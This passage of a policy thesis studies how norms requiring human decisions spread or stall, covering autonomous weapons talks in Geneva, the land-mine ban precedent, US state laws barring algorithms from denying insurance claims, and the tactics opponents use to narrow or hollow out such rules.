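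The thesis is about governments, and most weapons makers have stayed out of the public debate. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is unusual because the supplier wanted a limit that the government refused.

### Norms that armies make in practice

Most research on norms looks at standards that diplomats debate in public. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that armed forces also create norms when they develop, test and use weapons, because repeated practice changes what soldiers and officials consider appropriate. On this view, the norm keeps changing even when negotiations fail, and by the time diplomats agree on an "appropriate" level of human control, operators may be used to much less.

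For decades, navies and armies have used air defence systems that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, since a person may have only seconds to react. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq misidentified a British jet and an American one and shot them down. Operators were present, but they depended on the system's classification of the target and had little time to question it. Governments continued to describe such systems as under human control, so "human control" came to include very brief supervision.

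Armies are getting far more practice with autonomous weapons in current wars. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants limits on AI, has tracked the deployment of about 200 autonomous weapon systems. They include some 3,000 Russian Veter drones that can detect and engage targets by themselves. This ability does not show how often operators use it, and activists say independent drone strikes are not yet widespread.

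AI also selects targets for weapons that people fire. On the first day of the war with Iran, an Anthropic chatbot helped American forces find almost 1,000 targets, according to Washington Post reporting cited by IANS. That is one every 86 seconds, a pace that can put pressure on reviewers even where policy requires human judgment. The figure does not prove that review was superficial, because many officers could have worked at once and spent much longer on each target.

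Bode and Huelss's argument is hard to test, because conduct can be common without being widely accepted as proper. Armies mistreat prisoners fairly often, for example, but most people don't conclude that this is acceptable. It would be clearer that practice had changed the norm if officials no longer felt any need to say a human was in control, but they have not reached that point yet. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, and the new wording will show whether that standard still holds.

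### What land mines suggest about a treaty without the great powers

Campaigners can get around the consensus rule, as they did for land mines. In May 1996 the parties to the same weapons convention agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention, and they signed one in Ottawa 14 months later. Human Rights Watch (2021) proposes the same route for autonomous weapons and also cites the later treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as precedents.

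The United States, Russia, China and India never signed the Ottawa treaty, but Bloomfield wrote in 2015 that they largely conformed to it. Companies can change too. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the ban on them.

Events since then have weakened this example. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. More than 150 countries remain in it, and the governments that left explained their decisions at length, which suggests they still recognised the norm. But the objectors' restraint seems to have depended partly on not needing the weapon.

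That is a bad sign for limits on autonomous weapons, which armies want much more than they wanted mines in 1997. Compliance would also be harder to check. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but the difference between a drone that requires human approval and one that does not may be a software setting. A treaty signed by the 76 willing states could still create a stigma and give suppliers a reason to refuse certain contracts. It would probably change Russian conduct less than the Ottawa treaty did before 2022.

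The willing states have also been slow to leave Geneva. Human Rights Watch (2022) urged them to find another forum. In 2025 most still considered the convention the best place to negotiate, according to Bruun and colleagues, presumably because the countries that make the weapons take part in it. Rauf thinks committed states are increasingly prepared to go elsewhere but will first wait to see what the 2027–2028 talks produce. The antipreneurs in Geneva therefore benefit from every small concession that keeps the talks going.

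### Why clinician-decision laws passed

Health care is the clearest case of rules requiring human decisions spreading from one American state to another. California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. When a health insurer reviews whether treatment is medically necessary, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny, delay or modify it. Insurers may use software to help, but it must use the patient's own history and may not replace the professional's decision. Insurers may still approve treatment automatically, so the law requires human decisions only where they can hurt patients.

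At least four other states passed similar laws in 2025, with different wording:

- Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial personally and exercise independent medical judgment.
- Maryland forbids AI tools to deny, delay or modify care.
- Nebraska forbids an insurer to use an algorithm as the sole basis for such a decision.
- Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly".

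The norm has support in both parties. Republicans controlled the legislatures of Arizona, Nebraska and Texas, and Democrats controlled Maryland's. California then extended the norm beyond insurance with the 2026 law protecting clinicians' judgment when they use AI tools, which Newsom signed alongside Senate Bill 947.

These laws had advantages over rules on dismissal. Doctors are an organised and trusted profession, and the California Medical Association sponsored Senate Bill 1120. The status quo also favoured the laws, since California already required a licensed professional to make these denials. Insurers who wanted software to decide would have had to argue for a change, whereas employers are already free to automate dismissals. This is the result Bloomfield's theory would predict.

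Public anger also helped. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer picked out the claims and the doctors signed them off in batches. Cigna said the process covered routine procedures and sped up payment. Later that year, patients' families sued UnitedHealth over an algorithm that they said cut short elderly people's care. Legislators in several states therefore had the same reason to act, and some might have done so without California's example.

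The Cigna case also shows how little a human-decision requirement can achieve. A licensed professional formally made every decision, but at 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take only about 100 hours of doctors' time. The Arizona law is meant to prevent this by requiring individual review, but none of these laws sets a minimum time. An insurer could comply with Nebraska's wording by adding a doctor who relies almost completely on the algorithm.

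### Four ways to resist a norm

"Stopping" a norm can mean several things, and they differ in how much of it survives.

| Form of resistance | What happens to the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | It never becomes law | The vetoes of California's driverless truck bills |
| Delaying | It starts later | Colorado's right to human review |
| Narrowing | It covers fewer decisions | California's privacy rules |
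| Hollowing out | It covers the same decisions but demands little | Doctors approving denials in batches |

Blocking or delaying laws slows a cascade because it leaves fewer working laws for others to copy. Narrowing laws or hollowing them out does not slow it, and may even speed it up, because weak laws are easier to pass. Granovetter's model depends only on how many actors have adopted something, so a weak law counts as much as a strong one. If thirty states banned decisions made "solely" by software, the norm would appear to have spread widely, even if employers everywhere complied by having someone quickly sign off on the software's decisions.

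Opponents have a second reason to act early. States copy one another's wording, so a phrase that lobbyists win in the first law can reappear in many later ones. Changing "assist" to "primarily" in one Californian bill took a few weeks, but making the same change in thirty statutes would take years. Campaigners can also benefit from acting early, because a demanding definition in an early law gives every later legislature a model.

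Early on, businesses probably do better to narrow a bill than to block it. A blocked bill often returns, and its supporters can use the defeat to rally others. A narrow law gives legislators something to show voters and an excuse to turn to other subjects.

### When accepting the principle becomes a trap

Opponents who narrow a rule usually accept the principle behind it, and others may later hold them to that principle. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment in *The Community Trap* (2001), a study of the European Union's eastward enlargement. Several western governments expected to lose money or influence if the community expanded. But they had said for decades that it was open to every European democracy, and supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of it. The reluctant governments could not refuse without looking dishonest, so they gave way.

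Entrapment requires an actor to state a principle publicly, somebody to point out when its conduct does not match, and the actor to care what the audience thinks. CalChamber, a trade association, met the first condition when it told legislators that "there should be a human in the loop". Campaigners can ask at the next hearing what the human should do, and CalChamber can no longer answer that no human is needed. Similarly, the European Commission had said that it did not intend to weaken data protection, which helped defenders of Article 22 attack its proposal as inconsistent with that stated intention before the Council retreated.

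In Geneva the effect is weaker. Since 2019 the objectors have accepted that people must stay responsible for the use of weapons, and campaigners often quote this. That acceptance may explain why the United States let the sentence on human control and judgment stay in the September text. But it has not brought the objectors closer to a treaty, and the American change of vote in 2025 shows that a new government can abandon its predecessor's position with few consequences.

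Actors avoid entrapment mainly by keeping principles vague. "Human control" can describe a person approving each target or a person switching on a drone, so a government can sincerely endorse the phrase and still refuse every rule. Bloomfield's warning about new norms applies here, because actors can argue for years over how to apply a principle without ever applying it. Entrapment works best when a principle is specific enough for somebody to show that an actor has broken it. The old Californian rule that any denial must come from a licensed professional is specific enough, unlike a promise to keep humans at the centre of AI.

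### Signs that a norm has stalled

For a while, a norm that is spreading slowly looks the same as one that has stalled. Women's suffrage, for example, took more than 80 years to reach twenty countries. Four measurements would help to distinguish the two.

The simplest measure is the number of new adoptions each year, counting only laws that have taken effect. Researchers should compare it with the number of bills introduced. If legislators keep introducing bills and few pass, opponents are probably holding the norm back. If introductions fall too, the campaigners may have lost interest or run out of money. Clinician-decision laws were spreading in 2025 by this measure. In Geneva, the number of convention parties calling for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to 70 a year later, so support was growing even as the talks failed.

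A law's exemptions show how much of the norm it adopts. The best measure is the share of relevant decisions the law covers, but governments seldom publish it. A rough substitute is the share of businesses covered, which was only a tenth for California's final privacy rules. A federal law generally prevents state health insurance laws from applying to plans in which employers pay workers' medical bills directly, and these plans cover most Americans who get insurance through a job. If each new law exempts more than the last, the norm may be narrowing even as more governments adopt it.

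Enforcement is harder to interpret, because a regulator that brings no cases may be supervising companies that comply, or may not be looking. Random audits would show which is true, particularly if auditors recorded how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they changed the result. Nobody can apply this test to Senate Bill 947 before it takes effect in July 2027. If the labour commissioner has brought no cases two or three years later, and dismissed workers still report that nobody examined their files, the law will be in force but have little practical effect.

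The last sign is a change in what opponents argue. Opponents of a rising norm tend to move from denying the problem, to saying that existing law covers it, to disputing the details of a new rule. California's business groups were disputing details by 2025. The United States has moved the other way on autonomous weapons, from voting for a resolution in 2024 to warning against global control of the technology a year later. It would be an even worse sign for campaigners if a government let machines choose targets and stopped justifying it.
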